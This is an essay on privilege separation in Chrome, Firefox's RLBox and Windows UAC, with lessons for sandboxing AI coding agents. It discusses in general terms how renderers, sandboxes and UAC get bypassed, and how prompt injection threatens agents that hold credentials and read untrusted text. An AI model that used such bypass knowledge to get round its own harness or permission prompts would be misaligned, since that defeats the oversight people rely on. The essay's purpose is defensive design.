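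The renderer had the same difficulty because it handled pages from many sites. To protect those sites, the developers had to put the boundary around each site's data. Removing more operating-system rights from a shared renderer would not have helped.

Developers can make the same mistake with a coding agent. A container that hides the home directory protects the developer's laptop. But if the agent inside it holds a token that can push to the company's main repository, the container doesn't protect the repository, which may be more valuable than the laptop.

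### One process per site

Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, describe the second split, in which Chrome dedicates each renderer process to a single web site. Suppose a page on attacker.com embeds a page from bank.com. Each vertical bar here is a process boundary:

```
before:  attacker.com + bank.com  |  browser process
after:   attacker.com  |  bank.com  |  browser process
```

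A "site" here means the scheme and the registered domain name, so `https://mail.example.com` and `https://shop.example.com` both belong to `https://example.com`. A boundary around each full host name would have been tighter, but it would have broken pages that change their declared domain at runtime to communicate with pages on sibling subdomains. Up to 13.4% of page loads did this.

Embedded pages, called *iframes*, caused most of the work. The rendering engine had been written as if every frame of a page were in its own memory. Now each renderer keeps a placeholder for any frame in another process, and the browser process carries permitted messages between renderers. Features that covered the whole page needed rewriting. Find-in-page, for instance, used to search every frame in turn. Now the browser process has to collect matches from several renderers without revealing to one site whether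 a word appears on another.

Separate processes weren't enough, because a page may legitimately load images and scripts from other sites. An attacker's page could request the user's bank statement as if it were an image. The statement wouldn't display, but its contents would still be in the renderer's memory. Chrome therefore filters responses before they reach the renderer, which Reis and colleagues call Cross-Origin Read Blocking. It withholds another site's HTML, XML and JSON, the formats most likely to carry private data, unless that site permits the access.

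Web servers often mislabel their files, so the filter also checks whether the start of a response matches its labeled format. Relying on labels alone would have blocked 20% of responses and broken many pages. With the extra check, the filter blocks less than 1% but lets doubtful cases through.

The browser process also has to check each renderer's requests, since a hijacked renderer can misreport which site it is displaying. The browser process records each renderer's site, refuses requests for another site's cookies or passwords, and can shut down a renderer that makes such a request. These checks came later than the process split. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation*, Chrome 67 turned on site isolation for desktop users to defend against attacks that read memory, and Chrome 77 added protection against fully hijacked renderers. Between those releases, the browser process could still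 act as a confused deputy for a renderer that misreported its site.

Browser extensions created another security gap because they could fetch data from other sites through scripts that ran inside ordinary web pages. The browser process couldn't distinguish those requests from an attacker's, so when a user had such an extension, the filter often had to let through data from every site. The developers responded by moving the requests into the extension's own process.

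### The part played by Spectre

The project began as a defence against renderer bugs, but the Spectre attack, disclosed in January 2018, made it urgent. Processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the work remain in its cache. A program can recover information from those traces by timing its own memory accesses. Researchers showed that JavaScript on a web page could use this technique to read memory elsewhere in its process.

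Software checks had kept one site's code from reading another site's data within the same process. Spectre matters for privilege separation because an attacker can use it to bypass those checks without a bug in the browser.

Browser makers first tried to make Spectre harder to exploit. They gave JavaScript less precise clocks, but attackers can build their own clocks or amplify the timing differences. They also changed their JavaScript compilers, which slowed some programs by up to 15% and still missed some variants. Site Isolation instead keeps other sites' secrets out of a page's process, on the assumption that the page can read everything there. After adopting Site Isolation, Chrome restored the precise clocks and removed the compiler changes. Some related attacks read across process boundaries and still need fixes in the processor or the operating system.

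Prompt injection doesn't require a bug either, so in an agent harness, leaving a secret out of the prompt protects it better than including it with a rule against revealing it.

### Five years of engineering and a tenth more memory

Reis and colleagues measured the effect on Chrome users on Windows in October 2018, comparing equal groups with and without Site Isolation:

| Measure | Without | With |
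|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Time until a page shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same after pressing back or forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Across the range of users, memory use rose by 9% to 13%, and pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content. The number of processes grew much more than memory use did because each process had less to do. Chrome also puts embedded frames from the same site into one process, even across tabs, and keeps a spare process ready for the next page. It normally starts a new process while waiting for the network, which hides the delay. Going back or forward slowed down more because those pages often load from the cache, with no network wait.

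Averages hide some expensive pages. In a laboratory test with a single tab open, one gaming site needed ten renderers and 89% more memory.

Site Isolation took much more work than OpenSSH's privilege separation, which took a few thousand lines of code. Over five years, about 350 contributors added or changed some 450,000 lines in 9,000 files, and the top 20 contributors made 72% of the commits. To limit the risk, the team first isolated browser extensions, which affected about 1% of page loads, and then let companies choose particular sites to isolate. When the full version reached everyone on desktop, users and developers reported around 20 implementation bugs, none serious enough for the team to turn it off.

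Some of that difference comes from the size of a browser, and some from the boundary each project had to create. OpenSSH's developers could wrap existing function calls, while Chrome's had to separate frames that the original design had put in the same process. An agent harness whose tools, memory and credentials share one process will probably become harder to split as more features depend on that arrangement.

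### Partial protection on phones

Phones have less memory, so Chrome on Android isolates only some sites. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, these include sites where people generally log in, sites where the user has entered a password or signed in through another service, and sites that send a certain security header. Other sites can share renderer processes, and the browser process stops those renderers from requesting data that belongs to an isolated site. In Chrome 77, this partial isolation increased memory use by about 3% to 5%.

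Chrome doesn't use Site Isolation on Android devices with less than 2 GB of memory. Android WebView, the component that other apps use to show web pages, doesn't use it either. Chrome on iPhones also lacks Site Isolation because Apple's WebKit engine, which Chrome uses there, doesn't support it.

The Android rule is sensible when memory is limited, since an attacker gains little by stealing a page that anyone can read. But it depends on guessing correctly which sites hold something the user could lose. People at higher risk can turn on Android's Advanced Protection mode, which isolates every site on devices with at least 4 GB of memory, according to 9to5Google. Firefox went further and turned on site isolation by default on Android in January 2026, according to release notes quoted in the forum thread *Site Isolation (Fission) now appears to be active in Firefox on Android*.

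### Attacks that still get through

Site Isolation reduced one class of attack. Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs from 2014 to 2018 that let a page bypass the same-origin policy and read another site's documents, which separate processes are meant to prevent. Chrome received nine such reports in the six months before Site Isolation launched on desktop and two in the six months after, and Site Isolation mitigated both of those. The numbers are small, and researchers may simply have turned to other targets.

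Some bugs exposed one site's data to another despite this separation. Fourteen exposed images or media, which Chrome still allows into other sites' renderers because so many pages use them. Five leaked information through timing attacks that work across processes. Another came from a mistake in how Chrome assigned pages to processes, which put the attacker's page in the victim site's renderer.

Attackers also continue to take over renderers. Chromium's developers counted between 5 and 15 potentially exploitable renderer bugs in each release from Chrome 69 to 73, with no decline despite years of training, testing and bug bounties. In June 2026, attackers were exploiting a flaw that let them run code inside the sandbox (Poireault, 2026, *Google Releases Patch for Chrome Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*). Three months later, a single update fixed 230 vulnerabilities, including another for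 which attackers already had an exploit (Markovic, 2026, *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)*).

An attacker who has hijacked a renderer needs a second flaw, called a *sandbox escape*, to reach the user's files. Google patched one in March 2025 that attackers had already used. Intruder's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025) places it in Mojo, the code that carries messages between Chrome's processes. On Windows, Mojo could supply an incorrect handle, a reference to something the operating system controls, such as a file or a process. The attackers sent phishing emails with a link to media outlets, educational institutions and government organisations in Russia, and opening the link in Chrome was enough to infect the machine.

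The flaw was in the channel between worker and monitor, which the split requires. The attackers first needed a separate exploit to run code, so the sandbox did make the attack harder. But Site Isolation offers little protection after this kind of escape if the attacker gains the rights of the browser process, because that process can reach every site's data.

The network service, which parses traffic for all sites, is another large target. A Chromium security document calls it "the doom zone". Giving each site its own network service would contain an attack much better but would multiply the number of processes again.

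### The Rule of 2

Chromium's developers use a short rule to decide which code needs a sandbox. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to pick no more than two of the following:

- untrustworthy inputs
- an unsafe implementation language
- high privilege

Chromium's security team generally refuses new code that combines untrusted input, an unsafe language and high privilege, and this has delayed some features. An unsafe language is one such as C or C++, in which a programming mistake can corrupt memory. High privilege includes anything that runs with the user's full rights, such as the browser process. A C++ parser for files from the internet therefore has to run in a sandbox.

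A programmer can also comply by changing the language or the input. Chromium replaced a C++ JSON parser in the browser process with one in Rust, a memory-safe language. Input is acceptable if cryptography proves that it comes from a trusted company. A sandboxed process can convert a complicated format into a very simple one, such as a PNG image into raw pixels, before a privileged process handles it. Some older code still breaks the rule, including the network service on Windows, which is written in C++ and has no sandbox by default. Firefox's developers found a less demanding option for some C and C++ code, which is to isolate individual libraries inside a process.

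Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, pointed out that the rule resembles his own "lethal trifecta" for AI agents, the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. But Chromium's rule mainly addresses memory corruption, which a safe language can remedy. A safe language does nothing against prompt injection, so a harness written in Rust still has to restrict either what the model reads or what the agent can do.

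Converting the input to a simpler form is more promising for agents, but Chromium's documentation warns that a well-formed message can still carry a hostile value. For example, a file path containing `../` can lead out of the permitted folder, so the privileged process has to check where the path leads before opening the file. A harness has to check the arguments of a tool call in the same way.

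## Firefox: isolating third-party libraries inside one program

A browser uses dozens of outside libraries to decode images, sound, video and fonts. Most are written in C and run inside the renderer, alongside the page that uses them. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020), in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, describe RLBox, a tool for putting a single library in its own small sandbox. They built it with Mozilla, Firefox's developer, and had to fit it into a browser whose code trusted every library completely.

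### Why one process per site was too coarse

Site Isolation separates pages from different sites, but pages also load media from elsewhere. When Narayan and colleagues crawled 500 of the most popular web sites, 93% loaded at least one media file from another *origin* (roughly, another full host name), and the median site loaded 30. If one of those files exploits a bug in a decoder, the attacker controls the renderer of the page that embedded it.

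Pages on the same site can also endanger each other. Google lets anyone publish a page on `sites.google.com`, which counts as the same site as `mail.google.com`, so one renderer may hold pages from both. The researchers published such a page with a video that exploited an old decoder bug, and restored the bug in test copies of Firefox and of Chrome with Site Isolation. The video triggered the bug in both browsers. An attacker who then took over the renderer could have read the victim's email.

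Libraries are good candidates for isolation because most of them need very few rights. An attacker who hijacks an isolated image decoder can do little more than change how images look, as with the JPEG converter that Bernstein approved of. Isolating the JavaScript engine would achieve much less, since an attacker who controlled it could still run any script in the page.

Firefox's developers had been exploring a single sandboxed process for several media libraries. With that design, an attacker could exploit the buggiest library to gain the powers of the most capable one. Zlib, for example, decompresses the HTML and scripts of web pages, so an attacker who reached it through a bug in an audio library could rewrite a page's code. Narayan and colleagues therefore mostly used a separate sandbox for each combination of renderer, library, origin and content type.

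### Fault isolation or a separate process

RLBox can run a library in a separate process that has access to few system calls and shares some memory with the renderer. It can also keep the library in the renderer's process and use *software fault isolation*, in which a compiler adds instructions that keep the library's memory accesses inside an assigned region and its jumps within permitted code.

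The choice affects speed because an image decoder and the browser call each other constantly, often once per row of pixels. The researchers timed an empty call, and then loaded 11 web sites with six libraries sandboxed:

| Measure | Fault isolation | Separate process |
|---|---|---|
| Empty call (0.02 µs with no sandbox) | 0.22 µs | 0.47 or 7.4 µs |
| Increase in page load time | 3% | 13% |
| Increase in peak memory | 25% | 18% |

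A separate process can respond in 0.47 µs only if it keeps a processor core busy while it waits. The 13% figure depends on reserving a core for the sandboxed processes and on switching between busy and idle waiting at the right moments. With idle waiting alone and no reserved core, pages took 167% longer to load. The extra memory is temporary under either method, because the browser can discard a sandbox once the file is decoded.

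### Tainted types

Isolation stops a hijacked library from writing to the browser's memory, but the browser still acts on the values the library returns. Suppose an image decoder reports the width of a picture, and the browser copies that many pixels into a buffer. An attacker who controls the decoder can report an enormous width, making the browser a confused deputy that writes past the end of the buffer for the attacker.

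RLBox addresses this with C++ types, which tell the compiler what a program may do with each value. It gives everything that comes out of the sandbox a *tainted* type. A simplified version of the width example looks like this:

```
// Before: the browser trusts the decoder
int width = get_width(image);

// After: the result has a tainted type
tainted<int> width = sandbox_invoke(box, get_width, image);

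if (width > 0) { ... }        // error: the program won't compile

int checked = width.verify([&](int w) {
    return (w > 0 && w <= buffer_width) ? w : 0;
});
```

The browser can call the library only through `sandbox_invoke`, which always returns a tainted value. The programmer may do arithmetic with the width, but the result is tainted too. If the code branches on the width, the compiler reports an error. The programmer clears the error by calling `verify` with a *validator*, a short function that checks the number and returns an ordinary integer. In this example, a zero means the check failed and the browser should abandon the image.

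An attacker can still get a wrong width past the validator if it fits the buffer, but that only distorts the picture. So the programmer can check what the browser needs, such as that a row fits in the buffer, rather than what the library's documentation promises, such as that the current row number never exceeds the image's height.

RLBox performs some checks automatically. When the library returns a pointer, RLBox makes sure it points into the sandbox's memory. It also rejects code that would pass the library a pointer to the browser's memory, since an attacker could use the address to plan a further attack. Another thread in the sandbox could change a value in shared memory after the browser has checked it, so RLBox requires a validator that copies the value first and checks the copy.

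Libraries sometimes call functions in the browser, for example to ask for more of an image file. The programmer has to register each function that the library may call, and RLBox marks the arguments the library passes as tainted. An attacker might still call a registered function at an unexpected moment, so RLBox lets the programmer withdraw the registration when the library no longer needs the function.

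### Converting a library piece by piece

The researchers first tried to add these checks by hand. Garfinkel, Narayan and colleagues (2020) recall in *The Road to Less Trusted Code* that they had expected the isolation technology to be the hardest part, but it was easy compared with changing Firefox so that it no longer trusted the libraries. A 19-line excerpt from one image-decoding function needed seven kinds of change. The researchers kept finding checks they had missed, and their patches became so unwieldy that they abandoned the patches and wrote RLBox.

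With RLBox, the compiler's errors serve as a to-do list:

1. The programmer creates a dummy sandbox, which passes calls straight to the ordinary library but still gives the results tainted types.
2. The programmer converts the library calls one by one. Where the compiler objects to a tainted value, a function called `unsafeUnverified` can remove the taint for the time being.
3. The programmer then replaces these exceptions with proper handling, writing validators where the compiler shows that the browser needs them.
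4. Once the exceptions are gone, the programmer replaces the dummy with a real sandbox. Any library call that nobody converted now causes a build error.

Firefox builds and runs after each change, so reviewers can approve a conversion in small parts. Security reviewers can focus on the validators. A few uses of `unsafeUnverified` may stay for good reason. For example, decoded pixels can go to the screen without a slow extra copy, because any sequence of bytes is a harmless picture.

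The same order would suit an agent harness. Its developers could first route every tool call through one interface that labels the results as untrusted, while the tools still run as before, and move the credentials out of reach last. Users would get little protection until then, so a half-finished conversion could make them feel safer than they are.

Narayan and colleagues report that isolating a library took, on average, a little over two days and about 180 lines of code. The compiler flagged 100 places in the six libraries' calling code that needed a check, and 35 different validators, averaging two to four lines each, performed these checks. The researchers found the validators the hardest part to write because the programmer has to know what each value means.

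The two-day average is probably optimistic for a complicated library, because it leaves out the JPEG and PNG decoders and because the people doing the work had also invented RLBox. The researchers converted those two decoders while they were still building RLBox, and the decoders contained 79 of the 100 places and needed 25 of the 35 validators.

### What Mozilla shipped

Mozilla first sandboxed Graphite, a library that arranges the letters of certain complex fonts. Mozilla considered it too small to justify its own process and too specialised to be worth rewriting in Rust. The sandboxed version reached Linux users in Firefox 74 and Mac users in Firefox 75, both in 2020. Sandboxing made Graphite's own code 85% slower in a stress test, but few pages use such fonts, and the researchers judged that users wouldn't notice.

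The shipped version uses WebAssembly, a portable code format designed to run safely inside browsers. Mozilla compiles the library to WebAssembly, translates the result into C, and builds that C code with the rest of Firefox. The translated code still has the restrictions on memory and jumps. In December 2021, Firefox 95 extended the sandbox to all of Mozilla's supported desktop and mobile platforms. It isolated Graphite, the Hunspell spelling checker and the Ogg media library. Firefox 96 added the XML parser Expat and the font decompressor WOFF2.

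Mozilla's current developer documentation, *RLBox sandboxing*, lists these five and SoundTouch, an audio library. None of the six libraries from the performance tests is on the list. Mozilla has said that some components are unsuitable for this sandboxing because they share too much memory with the rest of the program or would become too slow. It also runs audio and video codecs in a dedicated process, which gives them some protection.

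Image decoding remains a gap in Firefox's use of RLBox. When a flaw in the image library libwebp forced Mozilla to rush out Firefox 117.0.1, somebody asked in Mozilla's *[meta] Libraries/components to sandbox using RLBox* whether the sandbox had reduced the danger. The reply was that libwebp probably wasn't sandboxed, perhaps for performance reasons. RLBox made the overhead of isolation low enough for small, seldom-used libraries, but Mozilla has not extended it to every decoder that attackers care about.

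Firefox also still supports builds without the sandbox, and code that is correct with the sandbox can be wrong in those builds. This is because some libraries store the address of a browser function in a global variable. In a WebAssembly sandbox, each copy of the library has its own version of that variable, but in an ordinary build all copies share one. Mozilla warns that its automated tests don't cover the unsandboxed builds. The consequences have been harmless so far, but OpenSSH's optional mode without privilege separation caused a worse bug. A harness with an optional sandbox therefore needs testing both with and without it.

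### When the other side of a call turns hostile

RLBox gave the interface an unusual amount of attention. Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022) found in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* that most of the recent tools for splitting existing programs concentrated on isolating memory and did little to check what crossed the boundary. They set out to measure what a hijacked component could do through an unmodified interface.

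The tool ConfFuzz runs an ordinary program and picks a place where a developer might split it, such as the calls between an application and a library. It treats one side as hostile and the other as the victim. As the program runs, ConfFuzz changes the values that the hostile side sends, including arguments, return values and shared data, while a memory checker watches for errors in the victim. It then discards duplicate crashes and looks for the smallest set of changes that reproduces each remaining crash.

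The researchers tested 25 applications and 36 interfaces in 39 combinations and found 629 distinct flaws. Of these, 379 let a hostile library attack the program that used it. The other 250 let a hostile program attack a library or internal component meant to guard something, such as an encryption key. Only three combinations had no flaws.

Most of these flaws were harmless in the original programs, where both sides of the call shared memory. ImageMagick, an image-processing program, has a function that the Ghostscript library can call to deliver a message. The function copies the message using an address and length that Ghostscript supplies. Checking these values used to be pointless, because a hijacked Ghostscript could write to ImageMagick's memory directly. Once Ghostscript is in a sandbox, an attacker who controls it can use the function to write anywhere in ImageMagick's memory, which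 defeats the isolation.

Attempts to protect OpenSSL's keys have a similar problem. One of its internal encryption functions takes three addresses from the caller: the data to encrypt, the place for the result, and the key. If developers isolate this function together with the secret keys, an attacker outside can pass the address of a secret key as the data, along with the address of a key the attacker knows. The function then returns the encrypted secret, which the attacker can decrypt. Hardy's compiler had the same flaw. OpenSSH's monitor avoids this particular attack because the worker can't specify the address of the data or the key.

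Callers may also break an unwritten rule about the order of calls. A library might rely on programs calling `init()` before `work()`, as honest ones always do. A hostile program can call `work()` first and make the library use uninitialized memory. The early-request fault in OpenSSH's PAM code was of this kind.

The count of 629 needs some caution because ConfFuzz detects crashes, and not every crash is a usable attack. The researchers also chose programs that nobody had adapted to distrust their own components, so the count doesn't show how many flaws a careful retrofit would leave. On the other hand, ConfFuzz tested only part of many interfaces and didn't check for leaked data. The researchers showed that some flaws were serious by extracting OpenSSL keys through both boundaries they tried. They also found a bug in the administration tool sudo that ordinary users could trigger by typing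 a short password, with no hostile component involved.

### Making the interface easier to check

An interface with few functions isn't necessarily safe. Lefeuvre and colleagues found no correlation between the number of functions and the number of flaws. The interface between the Apache web server and one of its add-on modules had a single function, yet ConfFuzz found 71 flaws in that interface. The function passes the module a structure with more than 75 fields, many of which point to other structures inside the server. Moving the boundary to the library the module relied on reduced the number of flaws by a factor of 5.5. Likewise, a harness isn't necessarily safe just because its only tool is a shell.

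In the three combinations without flaws, data flowed only one way. The program su, for instance, sends log entries to an auditing library and uses nothing the library returns. An agent's worker could write its logs through a one-way channel like this, but most of its work is useful only if somebody reads the result.

Where data must return, the researchers advise developers to copy it and check it before any other code uses it. In one of their tests, the download tool curl passed bad values from its HTTP library to its encryption library, which crashed even though the two libraries never communicate directly. Agent harnesses often forward data this way when they use one tool's output as another's input. Extra checks can't fix some interfaces, so developers have to redesign them. The OpenSSL function, for example, would have to track which locations hold valid keys.

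Automation helps less with checking values than with isolation. In *SoK*, Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024) reviewed 211 research works and 61 mainstream systems. They concluded that more automatic methods of splitting programs trade some security for convenience, because a tool has little information about what the data means. RLBox's compiler errors show where a check belongs, but a person has to decide which values are safe.

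The checking code can also be the weak point. In 2026, Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, to search Firefox for vulnerabilities. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, one of the bugs allowed an escape from RLBox through a gap in the logic that verifies values leaving the sandbox. The model had less success where Mozilla had removed a whole class of attack. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's process sandbox by altering *prototypes*, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit, in the privileged process. Mozilla had responded by freezing the prototypes by default, and its logs recorded many failed attempts by the model to use this route.

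Anyone splitting an existing program should therefore expect the checks to be a large part of the work. They are harder to write for an agent harness, because an agent's worker often returns prose or code. A three-line validator can confirm that a width fits a buffer, but no comparable test can confirm that a paragraph contains no hostile instruction. This is one reason some agent designs let models exchange only typed values, such as numbers and dates.

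## Windows: running administrators without administrator rights

Users barely noticed the splits in OpenSSH, Chromium and Firefox, but they did notice when Microsoft took administrator rights away from everyday Windows programs. A Windows *administrator* can install software for everyone on the computer, change system files and turn off security features. Before Windows Vista went on sale to consumers in January 2007, most Windows users used an administrator account all the time, so every program they started had administrator rights. TechNet Magazine's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* puts their share at over 90%.

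According to Microsoft, Windows 2000 and Windows XP made every new account an administrator by default. Developers wrote software for those accounts, and many programs came to require administrator rights unnecessarily, for example because they saved data in protected folders. Standard accounts were also unpleasant to use, since a standard user of Windows XP couldn't change the time zone while travelling.

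With User Account Control (UAC), Vista let people keep their administrator accounts but ran most of their programs without administrator rights.

### Two tokens and a prompt

When a program tries to open a file or change a setting, Windows checks the program's *access token*, a record of the user's identity, groups and privileges. Ben Fathi, then Microsoft's vice president for core operating system development, explains in *User Account Control* that Vista gave each administrator two tokens at sign-in. One was equivalent to a standard user's token, and the other had full administrator rights. Programs ran with the standard token unless the user approved the full one, a step called *elevation*:

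```
ordinary program --"run X as administrator"--> UAC SERVICE --> prompt
(standard token)                                                 |

if approved

v

X runs with full token
```

The prompt appears on a *secure desktop*, a separate display that ordinary programs can't draw on, so malware can't imitate the prompt there. An administrator can approve the request with a click, but a standard user needs an administrator's password, which lets a parent or an IT department decide whether to allow it.

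The UAC service is the monitor here, and the user's ordinary programs are the workers. OpenSSH's monitor carries out one operation and returns the result, but the UAC service starts a whole program with all the administrator's rights. Someone who approves an installer to add a game also allows it to turn off the firewall. Microsoft's *UAC Processes and Interactions* describes how Windows 7 colour-codes its prompts, partly by the program's publisher. The colour helps a user judge where a program came from, but not what it will do with its rights.

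The standard token still carries the user's identity, so malware that runs with it can read or delete the user's documents without triggering a prompt. UAC protects the operating system and the computer's other accounts, much as OpenSSH's split does after login.

### Integrity levels and the exception for screen readers

Programs with and without administrator rights now shared one account and one screen, so Windows needed another way to separate them. Before Vista, any program could send messages to any window on the user's desktop, and attackers could use this to control a more privileged program. Vista introduced *integrity levels*, which rank processes: ordinary programs run at Medium, elevated programs at High and system services at System. A process can't modify a higher-ranked process or send most kinds of message to that process's windows.

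This rule would have made Vista unusable for some people, because a screen reader running at Medium couldn't read an elevated program's window or press its buttons. According to Google Project Zero (2026), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, Windows therefore lets an accessibility program cross the barrier if it has a trusted signature and sits in a folder that only administrators can change. Windows starts such a program without a prompt, because a user might need it to answer the prompt.

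Microsoft probably could not have avoided some kind of exception, but the one it chose let attackers reach a high integrity level without Windows asking the user. This route remained in UAC's successor.

### Redirecting old programs' files

Many existing programs would have failed with a standard token, so Vista included a *compatibility shim*, a layer that lets old software run on a system it wasn't written for. The shim covers files and the registry, the database where Windows and its programs keep settings. Russinovich calls the shim "lightweight virtualization" in *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control*.

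Suppose an old game saves its high scores in its own program folder, which standard users can't change. Vista lets the game believe that the write succeeded and puts the file in the user's own folder instead:

```
game writes to:   C:\Program Files\Game\scores.dat
Windows uses:     C:\Users\Ana\AppData\Local\VirtualStore\
                      Program Files\Game\scores.dat
```

When the game next reads its scores, Windows looks for Ana's private copy first. Redirection of registry settings works in a similar way.

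The game keeps running, but two people who share the computer no longer see each other's scores. If Ana looks in the program folder, she finds an old file or none. If she runs the game as an administrator, Windows stops redirecting its file access, and her scores seem to disappear. Microsoft limited the shim to older 32-bit programs that didn't declare which rights they needed, so developers couldn't rely on it for new software.

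An agent harness can redirect writes in the same way for a build script that won't work unless it can write outside the project folder, with the same risk that people will later look for the file in the wrong place.

Microsoft also reworked some operations, such as changing the time zone, so that they no longer needed administrator rights. This takes more work than adding a shim, but it removes the prompt without creating a second copy of anything.

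### How people answered

Microsoft collected data from customers who agreed to send it anonymously. Fathi's figures compare Vista's early months with 2008, after its first service pack (a large update):

| Measure | Early Vista | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Different programs and tasks causing prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Windows components among the 50 most frequent causes | 17 | 29 |
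| Prompts that consumer administrators approved | 89% | 91% |

A session here lasted from logon to logoff, up to a maximum of 24 hours. Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts. Downloading a program with Internet Explorer often produced two warnings in a row, one from the browser and one from UAC.

Fathi worried that people were approving prompts out of habit. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this, since most requests presumably came from software people had chosen to run. Checking this would require knowing how often people refused harmful programs, but Fathi doesn't give that figure.

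A more damaging laboratory study found that only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a UAC prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. It is hard to make a sound decision about a request without knowing what caused it. When Microsoft tested new designs for Windows 7, 83% of participants could explain the prompt, but the reported results don't cover whether they would refuse a harmful one.

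One customer complained about having to confirm things they had just told the computer to do. Chromium's file picker avoids this because choosing a file also grants permission to upload it. UAC couldn't easily do the same because a request to elevate might come from the user's click or from malware running under the same account.

### How software makers answered

The number of programs and tasks causing prompts fell by 78%. Fathi credits developers who updated their software to run without administrator rights. Customers get annoyed when a program prompts them every time it starts, so its developer has a reason to fix it.

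The 78% probably overstates how much software changed. Microsoft counted an installer separately from the program it installed, and people install less as a computer gets older, a point Fathi makes about the falling number of prompts. But the list of the 50 most frequent causes of prompts supports the main claim. Windows components took up more of that list in 2008 even though Microsoft had already removed some of its own prompts, which suggests that outside developers had removed theirs faster.

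This was a lasting gain, and it helped even people who rarely saw a prompt. An office worker with a standard account could now run programs that had required an administrator. Fathi says UAC was meant to solve two problems. One was that software failed for standard users. The other was that people didn't know when a program was changing their system, and UAC's results on that problem were poor.

Prompts therefore worked better as pressure on developers than as a decision for users to make repeatedly. A harness developer can use that pressure by recording which tools cause the most prompts and redesigning them to need fewer rights. The pressure will be weaker than it was on Windows, because a coding agent can write a new shell command every time, and no software company will receive complaints about that command and fix it. Users of coding agents still face the repeated decision, and they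 also approve most requests.

### Windows 7 elevates some of its own programs silently

Microsoft wanted fewer prompts in Windows 7, and many of the remaining ones came from Windows itself. Under the new default setting, described in Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, Windows prompts when other programs try to make changes but not when the user changes Windows settings. Microsoft did this by marking selected Windows programs for *auto-elevation*, which gives them administrator rights without a prompt. Users could still choose to see every prompt, but few people change the default.

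In the test version, the UAC level was one of the settings that could be changed without confirmation. After intense criticism, two Microsoft executives promised in February 2009 that changing it would require a prompt, as CWmike reported in *Microsoft Caves, Will Change UAC In Windows 7*. A harness needs the same protection for its permission settings, and Codex provides some by making its settings folder read-only to the agent.

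The fix left a broader problem because, as Google Project Zero explains, the limited and elevated programs still shared an account, a user folder and a part of the registry. An auto-elevating Windows program could therefore run with full rights while relying on files or settings that any of the user's ordinary programs could change. Malware could change them to gain administrator rights without a prompt. Hardy's compiler had the same weakness, since it used its own authority to act on a file name supplied by someone else.

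UAC had been harder to bypass silently on Vista, because most ways to gain administrator rights still triggered a prompt. One public collection now lists 81 techniques for bypassing UAC. Microsoft has fixed some in major updates, but others still work silently on current versions of Windows 11, and malware regularly uses known techniques.

### Why Microsoft didn't call UAC a security boundary

Microsoft had taken a position on such attacks well before Windows 7. In February 2007, two weeks after Vista's consumer launch, Mark Russinovich wrote that UAC elevations didn't define a new security boundary. Microsoft's *Very informative UAC blog post from Mark Russinovich* repeated the statement.

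Microsoft uses *security boundary* to mean a barrier whose failures it treats as vulnerabilities and patches. Russinovich, quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft: UAC not a Security Feature*, explained that UAC is not one because its designers deliberately left openings between integrity levels so that old programs would work and Windows would be easier to use. He concluded that "potential avenues of attack, regardless of ease or scope, are not security bugs".

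Russinovich was candid about the design. Two sets of programs that share an account, a screen and a settings folder are hard to separate completely, and promising otherwise would have been misleading. But the policy also meant that fixing a bypass was no longer a priority. Unfixed bypasses accumulated for almost 20 years, and Microsoft had to deal with them when it tried to build something stronger on the same code.

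### Administrator Protection

Windows already used a better method of elevation for standard users. When an administrator types a password into a standard user's prompt, the approved program runs under the administrator's account. The user's ordinary programs can't alter that account's files or use its token, and Windows never elevates a program without a prompt. However, this method requires a second account with its own password, so it mainly suits technical support.

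Administrator Protection, a feature of Windows 11, creates the second account automatically. The account is hidden, has no password for the user to know, and keeps its own files and settings:

| | UAC with the default setting | Administrator Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Account that runs elevated programs | The user's own | A hidden one managed by Windows |
| Files and settings | Shared with ordinary programs | Separate |
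| Selected Windows programs | Elevate silently | Need the user's approval |

According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026), when a program needs administrator rights, Windows asks the user to authorise the operation, usually through Windows Hello (sign-in by face, fingerprint or PIN). Windows then creates a token for the hidden account and gives it to the program. It destroys the token when the program ends, so the next task needs a new one.

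Each grant is short but still broad, because the approved program has full administrator rights while it runs. Ending auto-elevation also brings back some of the annoyance that Windows 7 had removed. Thurrott's *Administrator Protection is Coming Soon to Windows 11* notes that users will see more prompts than before.

Separate settings also cause problems for old software. Microsoft warns that some programs rely on always having administrator rights, or on reaching the elevated account's files when they run without those rights. A program that saves its settings while elevated may fail to find them the next time it starts normally. Many programs had depended on the shared profile, which had weakened UAC.

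### Nine bypasses before release

Microsoft invited a Project Zero researcher to look for flaws while the feature was still in testing. The researcher found nine ways to gain administrator rights without a prompt. Microsoft fixed them all, some before the first release and the rest through security updates.

Some of the flaws were UAC bypasses that had been public for years, and others were mistakes in the new code. Five came from the exception for accessibility programs. In the original design, these programs still ran under the user's own account at a high integrity level, so the separate account did not protect them. Microsoft has since changed them to run with a restricted version of the hidden account's token.

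One bypass depended on five Windows behaviours rather than an obvious bug, and one of the five was a defence Microsoft had added against an earlier attack. The researcher had known about part of the problem for years but couldn't exploit it in practice under UAC. It became exploitable because Administrator Protection creates a fresh logon session for each elevation, a change that would normally improve isolation. Reviewers of a retrofit therefore have to test the new parts together with the old system, since each can look sound on its own.

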